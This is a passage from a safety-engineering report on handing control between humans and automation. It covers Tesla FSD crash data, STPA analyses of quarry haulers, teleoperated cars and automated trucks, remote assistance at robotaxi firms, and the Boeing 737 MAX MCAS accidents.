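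According to The Next Web, Tesla says that cars using FSD travel millions of miles for each major crash, but its robotaxis in Austin have reported crashes at roughly four times the human average. The two figures cover different kinds of crashes and driving. Tesla's published Autopilot rates also typically count only crashes in which an airbag or similar device fired. If people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile, it will look safer than manual driving even if it has no effect on safety.

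Crash databases also cannot include cases in which the automation prevented a crash. OECD's *Tesla's AI Self-Driving System Prevents Accident After Driver Passes Out* (2026) summarises news reports of a Cybertruck owner who lost consciousness on a freeway. FSD reportedly detected this, slowed down, switched on the hazard lights and pulled over. If so, the car did what the monitoring should have done in the Fairfield crash, if that driver's account is right. However, a single case publicised by the car's owner and Elon Musk is weak evidence of how often this works.

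Successful takeovers leave no crash report. A driver might look up after a minute of not watching, see a stopped lorry and brake with two seconds to spare. The 211 frontal collisions could be the failures among a thousand such moments or among several million. Tesla's cars can record when a driver overrides the system, so the company could estimate how often takeovers fail, but the Standing General Order requires it to report only the crashes.

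## Remote operators and truck safety drivers: requesting and returning control

A Tesla driver can take control by pressing the brake, but a remote operator has to exchange messages with the vehicle, sometimes through a fleet computer, both to take control and to return it. If a message is lost, the vehicle can end up with two controllers or none, so returning control late can be as dangerous as taking it late.

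### Requesting control of a quarry hauler

In *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, part of the University of York's safety guidance, Baumgart and Punnekkat apply STPA to driverless haulers in a quarry. The haulers carry crushed rock between two crushers, and people drive the excavator and wheel loader that fill the haulers. A computer system called Fleet Control assigns their missions and manages traffic. Sometimes a remote operator has to drive a single hauler, for example to start it in the morning or take it away for repair.

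Control passes to the operator and back in six steps:

1. The operator asks Fleet Control for a particular hauler.
2. Fleet Control grants or rejects the request.
3. If it grants the request, it sends the hauler an "Approve Checkout" message, which switches the hauler to remote control.
4. The operator drives the hauler.
5. The operator gives control back to Fleet Control.
6. Fleet Control sends the hauler a "Take Control Back" message, and the hauler accepts Fleet Control's commands again.

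The analysts found 15 unsafe control actions in their first brainstorming session and describe those for the request for control and its approval. They do not consider a missing request hazardous. An unintended request is hazardous because Fleet Control may release the hauler to an operator who does not know about it. The hauler could then enter an area where people are working, or squeeze somebody next to it. An unintended approval switches the hauler to remote control when no remote control is connected, so it may move with nobody in charge. A software fault or a transmission error could cause this.

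Baumgart and Punnekkat also rate a delayed request as harmless, with a frustrated operator as the worst result. That seems too optimistic, because a frustrated operator may give up and walk away before the request arrives. Fleet Control then releases the hauler to an operator who has left, which is the same outcome as the unintended request. A request should therefore expire if Fleet Control does not receive it within a short time.

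The rating of a missing request makes sense only because the operator takes control for planned jobs. If the operator also had to intervene when a hauler was heading towards a person, a missing or late request would be as hazardous as a missed takeover in a car.

### Giving the hauler back

Baumgart and Punnekkat describe how the operator returns control but do not list the ways this can go wrong. The four in the table are derived from their description and assume that a hauler under remote control ignores Fleet Control's commands.

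| Type | Operator's unsafe control action | Why it is hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Does not give back control when leaving the remote control unattended | Somebody may move the hauler by accident, and Fleet Control cannot stop it |
| Provided | Gives back control when a mechanic is still beside the hauler | Fleet Control starts the next mission and the hauler squeezes the mechanic |
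| Wrong timing | Gives back control too late, when the hauler is already on a road that Fleet Control has assigned to other haulers | The hauler is in a dangerous area, and Fleet Control cannot move it away |
| Wrong duration | Stops controlling the hauler before Fleet Control has confirmed the return, when the hauler is still rolling | Nobody can slow or stop it |

The mechanic's case calls for a check before the operator returns control, because the operator may be the only one who knows that somebody is there. The last case calls for a confirmation afterwards, because Baumgart and Punnekkat describe no message that tells the operator whether Fleet Control has accepted the hauler. An operator who gives up control therefore has to assume that Fleet Control has taken over.

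Fleet Control can also act unsafely during the return. It may send "Take Control Back" while the operator is still manoeuvring, or fail to send it after the operator has released control.

These failures are hard to find by examining one message at a time, which is Baumgart and Punnekkat's main criticism of STPA. The operator, Fleet Control and the hauler each hold a record of who is in charge, and the records can disagree. If the operator's record shows Fleet Control in charge of the hauler and Fleet Control's record shows the operator in charge, nobody is controlling it, even though both are acting sensibly given their records. Messages that are individually correct can also produce a deadlock. For example, the operator might wait for confirmation before releasing control, while Fleet Control waits for the operator to release control before confirming.

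The criticism is fair for the step in which analysts list unsafe control actions, but less so for the search for causes. In France's extension to STPA, analysts already consider what the human controller believes about the state of the automation, and an analyst who did the same for Fleet Control would find the disagreement. However, STPA has no procedure for working through every combination of beliefs. Baumgart, Punnekkat and a colleague have used Petri nets, a mathematical way of modelling states and the events that change them, to find such inconsistencies.

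### Driving through a camera

The York analysis covers who has control of the hauler but not how well the operator drives it. Hoffmann and Diermeyer (2021) studied remote driving in *Systems-Theoretic Safety Assessment of Teleoperated Road Vehicles*. In their system, a driverless car that cannot continue stops and contacts a control centre. An operator then watches video from the car's cameras and drives the car over the mobile phone network, using a steering wheel and pedals, until the automation can continue.

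They found 17 unsafe control actions for the brake command alone. In four, the operator does not brake when necessary. Six involve braking too much or too little, four involve braking too early or too late, and three involve releasing the brake too soon. They then found 27 causes for one of the 17, in which the operator does not brake for an object ahead.

| Problem | Examples of causes | Resulting unsafe action |
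|---|---|---|
| Lost connection | No network where the car is; lost data | The operator does not brake, because the object never appears on the display |
| Delay | Camera processing, network delay, the operator's own reaction time | The operator brakes too late |
| Poor picture | Object outside the camera's view; dirt on the lens; darkness; heavy image compression; distorted distances | The operator does not brake, because the object is invisible or seems to be outside the car's path |

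A driver in the car also faces darkness and slow reactions, but the camera, the network and the display give a remote operator many more ways to miss an object. An operator may also react slowly or wrongly for lack of training. Some of these causes probably lead to other unsafe actions. For example, if the lens makes a parked car look further away than it is, the operator may brake in time but too gently.

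A lost connection can also stop a correct brake command from reaching the car. The operator did press the pedal, so this is not an unsafe action on their part, and more training would not prevent it. The car has to be able to stop by itself when the connection fails, and Hoffmann and Diermeyer cite a published method for doing so. They also cite experiments in which a varying delay impaired driving more than a constant one. One remedy for delay is a display that shows the car's predicted position. Another is to have the operator send a path or a series of waypoints and let the car do the fine steering, which the delay then does not affect.

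Hoffmann and Diermeyer's control structure gives the operator only steering, throttle and brake commands, and omits taking and returning control. Their unsafe control actions therefore do not include handing the car back on a bend or before its automation is ready. Combining their control structure with the York one would cover both driving and transfers of control.

### A truck that leaves its operational design domain

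A truck with a safety driver has its human controller on board, while a fleet centre monitors it remotely. Cosmin-Spanoche (2024) modelled such a fleet in her UCLA master's thesis, *Developing safety metrics for human-system interaction in heavy-duty automated vehicles*. She based the model on the published safety reports of five companies, including Aurora and Kodiak Robotics.

The trucks weigh more than 15 tonnes and drive themselves on mapped highways in good weather or light rain. A safety driver drives them to and from the highway. The automation is nominally Level 4, but the driver watches the road and can take over at any time. Staff at the fleet centre monitor several trucks on a dashboard. They can warn the driver but cannot drive the truck.

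Cosmin-Spanoche drew event sequence diagrams, which start with a trigger and branch according to whether each later event succeeds or fails. Every branch ends in a completed trip, a delayed trip or a risk of collision. One diagram covers manual driving until the automation offers to take control. The driver may accept or keep driving, and both can lead to a completed trip. Two more diagrams cover the handover and the takeover. The last begins when a truck driving itself approaches the limit of its operational design domain.

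Suppose that the mapped part of the highway is about to end. One path through the last diagram runs as follows:

1. The automation should detect the limit and request a takeover, but it does not.
2. The driver could notice the limit without a request, but does not.
3. The truck passes the limit. The automation should now detect this and alert both the driver and the fleet centre, but it fails again.
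4. The driver still does not notice.
5. Somebody at the fleet centre sees that the truck has left its domain and tells the driver.
6. The driver takes over, drives on manually and completes the trip.

If nobody at the fleet centre had noticed, or if the takeover had failed, the path could have ended in a risk of collision. On other paths, the automation stops the truck safely and the trip is delayed.

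The trip ended successfully but included an unsafe control action. Between steps 3 and 6, the truck was driving itself on a road it was not designed for, so the takeover was too late by STPA's worst-case standard. The event sequence shows that no harm followed. Both facts are useful to an engineer, but a company that counted only end states would record the trip as a success and miss the late takeover.

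The path also appears to contain five chances to catch the problem, but that is reassuring only if they fail independently. An outdated map could make the automation miss both the approach to the limit and the exit. If the fleet centre's dashboard relies on the same map, its staff will not see the exit either. Only the driver could then catch the problem, and after months of reliable takeover requests, the driver may have stopped looking for the limit.

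### More steps to return control than to take it

Cosmin-Spanoche also modelled what the driver, the automation and the fleet centre do at the same time. Her method, concurrent task analysis, divides each party's goals into smaller tasks and records whether a task runs continuously, follows another, waits for a trigger or is an alternative to another. The driver has six main tasks, the automation seven and the fleet centre three. The driver and the automation both monitor the road and check continuously whether fallback is necessary, whichever of them is driving. The work of planning and carrying out the driving passes between them.

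The models show where one party's task depends on another's. When the driver decides to take over, there are only three steps: the driver decides, acts on the controls, and the automation detects the input. When the driver hands over, there are nine:

1. The driver judges whether a handover is feasible.
2. The driver requests it.
3. The automation receives the request.
4. The automation judges whether the handover is feasible.
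5. The automation approves or refuses.
6. The driver checks the answer.
7. The automation takes control.
8. The automation sends a confirmation.
9. The driver notices the confirmation.

It makes sense to require approval for returning control to the automation but not for taking it, because a driver may need control urgently but can usually keep driving for a few more seconds before handing it back. The approval step also lets the automation reject a handover in snow or outside the mapped area. The confirmation helps prevent the driver from letting go of the wheel too soon, but only if the driver waits for it.

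The quarry hauler works the opposite way. Its operator needs approval to take control, but the York description includes no approval or confirmation for returning it. Requiring approval makes sense because Fleet Control has to know which haulers it can route, and the operator is usually not in a hurry. But returning control of the hauler needs at least as much checking as returning control of the truck. After an incomplete handover, the truck's driver is still in the cab and may feel the truck drift, whereas the hauler's operator may have put the remote control down and left.

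### What the truck metrics would measure

Cosmin-Spanoche used the diagrams and task models to derive 29 metrics meant to reveal problems before a crash. Most would come from the truck's data log, and a few, such as the driver's reason for taking over, from interviews or surveys.

Ten measures concern control transitions. They include the share of attempted handovers and takeovers that succeed, how often the driver accepts a handover that the automation proposes, and the time from a takeover request to the driver's first manoeuvre. Two others measure the quality of a takeover by how close the truck came to a collision and how sharply it braked or swerved. Together, these would show when a driver responds quickly but badly.

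Five measures of fallback record how often the driver requests an emergency stop, how often the driver takes over when fallback is needed, how often the automation stops the truck, how often it does so because an inattentive driver has not responded, and how much delay this causes per shift. The share of stops caused by inattentive drivers would be especially useful because it includes missed takeovers that did not end in a crash.

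No metric directly measures a late return of control. The closest is the time a driver spends driving manually after the automation has become available, which Cosmin-Spanoche treats as a measure of trust. A long time might mean that the driver distrusts the automation, enjoys driving or has seen roadworks ahead. Waiting is not hazardous if the driver is alert, but it becomes a late handover in the STPA sense if the driver is getting drowsy. The measure would therefore be more informative alongside driver-monitoring alerts.

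The incident metrics count incidents per mile separately for when the driver and the automation are in control. If a driver takes over one second before an unavoidable crash, the metrics attribute the crash to the driver, although the automation created the danger. Recording who had control during the 30 seconds before each incident would reduce this problem. Each rate should also use only the miles driven in that mode, since otherwise whichever mode covers more miles will look worse.

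The thesis contains no measurements. Cosmin-Spanoche notes that someone with data from simulators or real trucks could assign a probability to each event in the diagrams.

### How human reliability analysis differs

STPA lists ways an operator might act unsafely, without estimating how often. Human reliability analysis estimates the chance that a person will fail at a particular task, and adjusts it for performance-shaping factors such as workload, training, fatigue and the time available. Engineers developed much of this method for control rooms in nuclear power plants.

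In one common approach, analysts multiply a basic error probability by a number for each factor that affects performance. Suppose that a fleet centre operator misses one alert in 1,000 under good conditions. If a heavy workload makes a miss five times as likely and poor training doubles that rate, the operator misses one in 100. An engineer can then compare the benefits of hiring more staff and improving training, which is not possible with only a list of unsafe control actions.

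The factors partly address Stoll's objection that a human failure rate holds only for a particular workload and working environment. They let the estimate change with the conditions, but only if someone has measured how much each condition affects the failure rate.

In *Exploring Performance-Shaping Factors for Human-Autonomy Teams in Automated Driving System Operations*, Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2024) examined which factors apply to a driver and a Level 3 car. One factor, time load, compares the time available for an action with the time it takes. They also looked for equivalents in the automation. A driver's fatigue, for instance, corresponds roughly to a computer with too little memory or degraded sensors, and experience corresponds to how thoroughly the developer has tested the system.

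They provide no error probabilities. Researchers would first have to collect failure data systematically for the hardware, the software and the people. Some factors in the automation are hard to quantify because they depend on decisions its designers made years earlier. Data on drivers are easier to find, since many experiments have measured workload, trust and takeover quality, but researchers still have to convert the results into probabilities. Experiments in which nearly every driver responds are a poor basis for estimating how often drivers fail to respond at all.

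Remote operators are a harder case. In *Human-Autonomy Teams*, Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025) also account for network delay, the number of vehicles per operator and the effort of switching between them. They acknowledge that validation is still difficult because few projects have collected data on remote supervision. Remote operators resemble nuclear operators more than drivers do in some ways, because they can have formal training, written procedures and a supervised workplace. These similarities make the method promising for remote operators but do not justify using error rates from nuclear plants.

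### Who answers when a vehicle asks for help

Calculating an error rate for remote assistance requires knowing how often remote staff intervene, but companies keep that number secret. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven US developers of automated vehicles for it, and all seven refused to provide it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

At most of these companies, remote staff advise the vehicle but do not drive it. For example, they might confirm that it can use a different lane around a road closure. The automation decides whether and how to follow the advice. Tesla's staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). At Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, only a US-based team that responds to crashes and other incidents can move a stopped vehicle, as The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*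 (2026) reports.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company has about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The agents in the Philippines need a local driving licence but not a US one.

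Waymo also reports more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, so its cars get at most roughly 1 minute 45 seconds of help per ride on average. The real figure must be lower, because agents also wait for requests and deal with crashes. This limit does not show whether most rides need a few seconds of help or a few rides need a lot.

Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, has its remote staff in Texas and Pennsylvania. They work 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). The company trains them to manage fatigue and restricts personal devices and irrelevant conversation in the workspace. Human reliability analysts would call all of these performance-shaping factors, but without error data nobody outside the company can tell whether a 12-hour shift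 is too long.

If nobody answers an Aurora truck's request, the truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, so a missing response should cause a delay rather than a crash. This depends on the truck finding somewhere safe to stop. Cars have the same weakness when a driver does not answer a takeover request.

The companies differ in how long a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote staff:

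| Company | Reported one-way delay |
|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 overseas |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from the vehicle, 80 to it |
| Zoox | 333 milliseconds at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not given |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph (16 km/h), a car travels about 1.3 metres in that time, compared with 4.2 metres at 50 km/h. The low limit is therefore a reasonable precaution, although 1.3 metres is still enough to hit a pedestrian beside the car. No research or federal standard has established how much delay is too much when remote operators advise the car instead of driving it.

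Network delay is probably a small part of the wait, so halving it might hardly change how long vehicles wait in the road. Markey had asked how long it takes from a vehicle's request until a person begins to help, and the figures in the table do not measure that. An agent who is busy with another car may take many seconds to answer, and then needs time to understand the scene.

The figures also don't cover how control returns to the automation after a person has driven or moved a car remotely. If a Tesla operator let go before the automation had taken over, or a Waymo responder returned a car to automated control while a police officer was standing in front of it, they would be repeating the unsafe actions derived for the quarry hauler. Regulators could ask companies what confirmation the operator gets and what the vehicle does in the meantime.

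### A wrong answer about a school bus

The NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Investigators described the bus as loading pupils at the time. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had supplied an outdated picture. These are only questions, so the case is evidence of a wrong remote response but not of a slow one.

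How to classify the error depends on whether advice counts as a control action. It does not under Leveson and Thomas's test of authority, because the automation can reject it. In that case, the unsafe control action is the car driving past the bus when it should have stopped, and the assistant's answer is a cause. If the assistant is a controller, the answer is itself an unsafe control action of the "provided" type. The assistant belongs in the analysis either way, even if it only gives advice.

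All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. This is plausible when the vehicle can detect the danger, such as a parked lorry in its path, but much less so when it has asked for help because it cannot interpret the scene. A car that is unsure whether it may pass a bus has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. It would be safer for the car to stay stopped whenever its sensors suggest a school bus with its stop sign extended, even if the remote assistant tells it to go.

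Waymo has had other problems with school buses. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query alone does not show that remote staff contributed to the other violations.

A single known case does not show that such errors are rare. Markey asked the companies to describe every crash, disengagement or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Aurora replied that its staff only give advice, but it did not list any events or say that there had been none. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) has announced legislation that would set standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff and for network delay, and would require companies to report on their operations. To be useful for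 human reliability analysis, those reports would need to include the number of requests, the response times, and how often the answers were wrong.

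## The Boeing 737 MAX: a hazard rating that assumed a fast pilot

Two crews lost control of new Boeing 737 MAX airliners when an automatic system wrongly pushed the nose down, even though airline pilots work in pairs and have far more training than most drivers. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Boeing had considered that the system might activate when it should not, but assumed when rating the danger that pilots would respond quickly and correctly.

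### What MCAS did and what the pilots had to do

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose further up when it was already high. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

Pilots raise the nose by pulling a control column, which moves the elevator, a hinged surface on the stabiliser. They then adjust, or trim, the stabiliser so that they can stop pulling. If the stabiliser is badly out of position, a pilot has to keep pulling hard, and eventually cannot pull hard enough.

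MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. It activated when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that pilots could stop or reverse the stabilizer's movement with trim switches on the control wheel. If the sensor reading was still high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches.

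A pilot therefore had to notice that the stabiliser was moving by itself, trim the nose back up until the column needed no force, and flip two cutout switches that disconnected the electric trim. The crew then had to trim by turning a wheel by hand. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash, gives two other responses that would have prevented the loss of control. The pilots could have trimmed fully after every activation, or not used the electric trim at all, because MCAS only reset after they had used it. Trimming in short bursts was dangerous because each burst left the nose trimmed a little lower and allowed another activation.

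Pulling the column on a 737 normally stops electric nose-down trim, but Boeing had designed MCAS so that pulling the column did not stop it. The pilots shared control with MCAS, which neither their manuals nor their training mentioned.

### The four hazard classes

Aircraft manufacturers sort possible failures into classes by their worst effect, and each class has a limit on how often its failures may occur. KNKT gives the limits for major and hazardous failures, and the limits for the other two classes are the usual values in aviation guidance.

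| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000, as a guide |
| Major | Less control or redundancy, or a noticeably higher workload | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or a crew too burdened to perform reliably | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | The aircraft cannot continue to fly and land safely | 1 in 1 billion |

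A failure's hazard class depends partly on how the crew is expected to respond, much as a car's integrity level depends on controllability. A stabiliser that moves by itself is a nuisance if the pilot corrects it at once, but can destroy the aircraft if nobody does. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major.

### Where the seconds came from

Boeing told the NTSB it had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and counter it with the ordinary controls, without needing exceptional skill or strength. It had also assumed that they would immediately trim away any extra force on the column and follow the procedures they had memorised. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and Boeing used them for all its models.

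KNKT puts the assumed response time at three seconds, while Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* gives four. The two figures may be measured from different moments, because FAA guidance on automatic flight systems allows at least one second for a pilot to recognise a failure and three more before recovery begins. The guidance requires test pilots to wait at least those three seconds before reacting, so that a very alert pilot doesn't make the test look too easy. The wait is not evidence that most pilots will have worked out the problem by then.

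Delay mattered less in Boeing's original design because MCAS could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees, which takes a little over two seconds at the rate in the Indonesian report. A pilot who waited longer would still be descending, but that activation would add no more trim. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed to improve handling near a stall. The hazard rating stayed at major, although a pilot who trimmed after three seconds now had to undo about 0.8 degrees, and one who waited ten seconds had to undo all 2.5.

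### What the simulator tests had shown

For the hazard tests, Boeing moved a simulator's stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate a failed sensor. The test pilots felt the nose drop and the column grow heavy, and could see the trim wheel turning. They had none of the other warnings that a failed sensor causes, and they could recover just by pulling back on the column.

The Indonesian report is inconsistent about whether Boeing simulated the stronger version's full movement of 2.5 degrees. One passage describes a low-speed simulator evaluation that rated it as minor, and another says Boeing never simulated it. The report is clearer that Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed the pilot would trim fully each time.

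Boeing also had evidence that a pilot could respond slowly. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to react to an unwanted activation and concluded that the condition could be "catastrophic", according to Fortune (2020), which cites the US House of Representatives' investigation. A Boeing employee emailed a colleague that November, "The reaction time was long."

A hazard rating has to cover slow pilots, so even one slow response matters, though it is weak evidence about the average pilot. The slow pilot in this case was a professional test pilot, and the test took place more than three years before Boeing made MCAS stronger. According to Plane & Pilot, investigators found that Boeing withheld the result from the FAA, airlines and pilots.

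The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the investigation's report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). It names faulty assumptions about pilot response times among the causes of the crashes. It also describes how information about MCAS reached separate FAA groups in fragments. Certification produced 88 "issue papers" on features of the MAX, none specifically about MCAS. Boeing replied that it had told the FAA many times about MCAS's wider operating range.

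An FAA office began reviewing MCAS in January 2019, between the two crashes. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* (2020) reports that the review's unfinished draft found that Boeing had complied with every certification requirement, but implied that the assumed reaction times were wrong. If so, the rules allowed a wrong assumption, and enforcing them more strictly would not have been enough.

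### What a slower pilot would have required of the design

Boeing would have struggled to keep the rating at major if it had assumed that some crews would take ten seconds to respond or trim only partly. According to KNKT, a hazardous rating would have required two further studies. One starts with each part that might fail and traces the effects, and the other starts with the accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The first could have shown that a single bad sensor was enough to set off MCAS.

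KNKT also estimates the sensor failure rate. About 250 MAX aircraft, each with two sensors, had flown about 500,000 hours in total, so one failure gives a rate of one per million sensor-hours. That rate is acceptable for a major failure but ten times too high for a hazardous one.

A rate based on one failure is very uncertain. KNKT also reports 25 false or unexpected stall warnings, mostly from failed angle-of-attack sensors, in over 240 million flight hours on all 737s. That is about one per 10 million flight hours, close to the limit for a hazardous failure, so Boeing might have been able to argue that one sensor was barely reliable enough. It could not have argued this if the failure had been rated catastrophic, because that limit is 100 times stricter. KNKT thinks a function whose failure is hazardous should not depend on one sensor in any case.

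Boeing had already built a more forgiving version of MCAS for the KC-46, a military tanker. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, that version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power to push the nose down. The pilot could switch it off by pulling back on the column, which a startled pilot is likely to do anyway.

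### One bad sensor, many alerts

The crews of both accident flights faced several warnings at once, none of them about the stabiliser. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started around take-off. Messages showed that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. On the Lion Air flight, a light also warned of a pressure difference in the system that gives the column its feel.

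Each alert suggested a different problem. The Lion Air captain asked for the Airspeed Unreliable checklist, and the first officer took more than a minute to find it. One step required the aircraft to be steady and in trim before the pilots compared their airspeeds, but MCAS kept moving the stabiliser, so the aircraft could not stay in trim. The first officer was still working through the checklist minutes later. Meanwhile, air traffic control gave the pilots eight heading changes, partly because the crew had not declared an emergency.

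The crew had cues that the trim was at fault, but these were easy to misread. Pilots learn to recognise a runaway stabiliser by its continuous movement, but under MCAS the stabiliser stopped by itself after about ten seconds, reversed when the pilot trimmed, and then paused for five seconds. The stick shaker may also have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel.

An alert that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have pointed to the cause. Boeing had intended every MAX to have this alert, but the software showed it only on aircraft with an optional display that Lion Air had not bought.

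The NTSB cites research in which competing alerts narrowed people's attention and delayed their response. It compares the 737 MAX crashes with Air France 447, where a series of failure messages did not help the crew find the right procedure. A driver who misses a takeover because of a phone needs to look up, but the MAX crews were already looking for the problem, and more alerts of the same kind would probably have made it harder to find.

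### What the Lion Air crews did

The same aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, on 28 October. The captain pulled back on the control column within two or three seconds, but the crew needed 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 MCAS activations to identify the problem and use the cutout switches. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit had pointed out that the aircraft was diving. The captain later switched the electric trim back on, saw the nose drop again, and switched it off for the rest of the flight.

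After landing, he recorded the airspeed and altitude messages and the pressure light in the maintenance log. He left out the stick shaker, the runaway stabiliser and the use of the cutout switches, which were back in their normal position. The next crew therefore lacked the information they most needed.

On flight 610, the captain pulled the column in less than two seconds, which was faster than Boeing had assumed, but he first trimmed the nose up about 11 seconds after MCAS began to move the stabiliser. Some drivers in takeover experiments are similarly quick to touch the controls before they understand the situation.

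The crew then extended the flaps, which disabled MCAS for about two minutes. The crew retracted the flaps without any discussion on the voice recorder, and MCAS resumed. It activated more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The captain countered it each time and kept the aircraft close to its altitude, but neither pilot used the cutout switches.

The captain then asked the first officer to take control, without mentioning the constant trimming. The first officer said "I have control" exactly one minute before the flight data recording ended. In that minute, MCAS trimmed the nose down for more than 20 seconds, and the first officer trimmed it up for about 10. The force he needed on the column rose to 103 pounds (47 kg), above the regulatory limit of 75 pounds (34 kg). He said that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was talking to air traffic control, answered that it was okay.

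### What the Ethiopian crew did

The Ethiopian captain began countering the first MCAS activation about 12 seconds after it started, but only partly reversed it. He fully countered the second, but the nose was still trimmed too low because of the first. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and used them, much sooner than the Lion Air crew of 28 October. The switches stopped MCAS but also disconnected the pilots' electric trim while they still had to pull hard to stay level.

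The recorder shows two very short nose-up trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, so the switches were probably no longer in the cutout position. Reconnecting the motor restored the pilots' electric trim, but it also reconnected MCAS. Five seconds after the inputs, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

| Flight | Type | Pilots' unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, 28 October | Wrong timing | The captain cuts out the electric trim too late, when MCAS has already activated 12 times |
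| Lion Air 610 | Not provided | The crew does not cut out the electric trim when MCAS keeps activating |
| Lion Air 610 | Provided | The captain hands over when nobody has told the first officer that the aircraft needs constant trimming |
| Lion Air 610 | Wrong duration | The first officer stops trimming up before the aircraft is back in trim |
| Ethiopian 302 | Wrong order | The crew cuts out the electric trim before trimming the nose back up |
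| Ethiopian 302 | Wrong duration | The crew ends the cutout when the sensor is still giving a false reading |

All of these follow an unsafe action by MCAS, which trimmed the nose down when the aircraft was not close to a stall. Only one row describes a response that is merely slow. A safety assessment based on how many seconds a pilot needs to respond would have missed most of the others.

### Where the investigators disagreed

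KNKT lists nine contributing factors for the Lion Air crash, without ranking them. They include the assumptions about pilots, the reliance on a single sensor and the missing information about MCAS, but also a badly calibrated replacement sensor and the crew's performance. Instructors had earlier noted that the first officer had difficulty handling the aircraft and that the captain needed to improve teamwork.

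The *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), from Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, defines the probable cause more narrowly, as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS because of a false sensor reading. AeroInside reproduces this finding in *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, and the flight-tracking service Flightradar24 notes that it concerns MCAS alone.

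The Ethiopian bureau left the American investigators' comments out of its report, so the NTSB (2022) published them itself. The NTSB (2023) criticised the investigation for paying too little attention to human performance and raised concerns about several other findings. France's accident investigators also published separate comments.

The American criticism is compatible with the NTSB's 2019 report, which concentrated on Boeing's assumptions. The NTSB said at the time that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions. It also held that a design should limit the consequences of human error, and an agency can believe that and still want to know what the errors were.

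The NTSB has the better case on this point. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had issued an emergency directive telling pilots to set the stabilizer trim switches to cutout and leave them there. Investigators need to explain why a crew who thought of the switches still lost control, because the answer affects training and procedures for other aircraft. Examining the crew's actions does not make the crew the main cause, just as the operator's phone use in Tempe did not excuse Uber.

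### What regulators have changed

The November 2018 directive still relied on pilots to pick the right procedure from among several alerts. In September 2019 the NTSB asked the FAA for more fundamental changes, in seven recommendations:

- Boeing should reassess every MAX hazard for which it had assumed an immediate, correct response, taking account of all the alerts the crew might face, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary.
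- Manufacturers of other airliners should do the same, and the FAA should alert foreign regulators.
- The FAA should develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and then write them into its rules.
- It should set standards for systems that show a crew which action comes first, and then require such systems on airliners.

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020 with a redesigned MCAS and new simulator training. According to KNKT, the redesigned MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle of attack is high, and it can never command more than a pilot can counter by pulling the column. A crew that takes minutes to understand the problem should therefore still be able to fly the aircraft, which makes the redesign a better safeguard than a revised estimate of how fast pilots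 react.

In December 2020 Congress passed a certification reform law requiring the FAA to have manufacturers use realistic pilot response times when they assess significant design changes. In August 2024 the FAA also revised its general rule on system safety assessments, under which no single failure may lead to a catastrophic condition. But the rule deals mainly with hidden and combined equipment failures, so it does not by itself give manufacturers the tested method for predicting pilots' responses that the NTSB had asked for.
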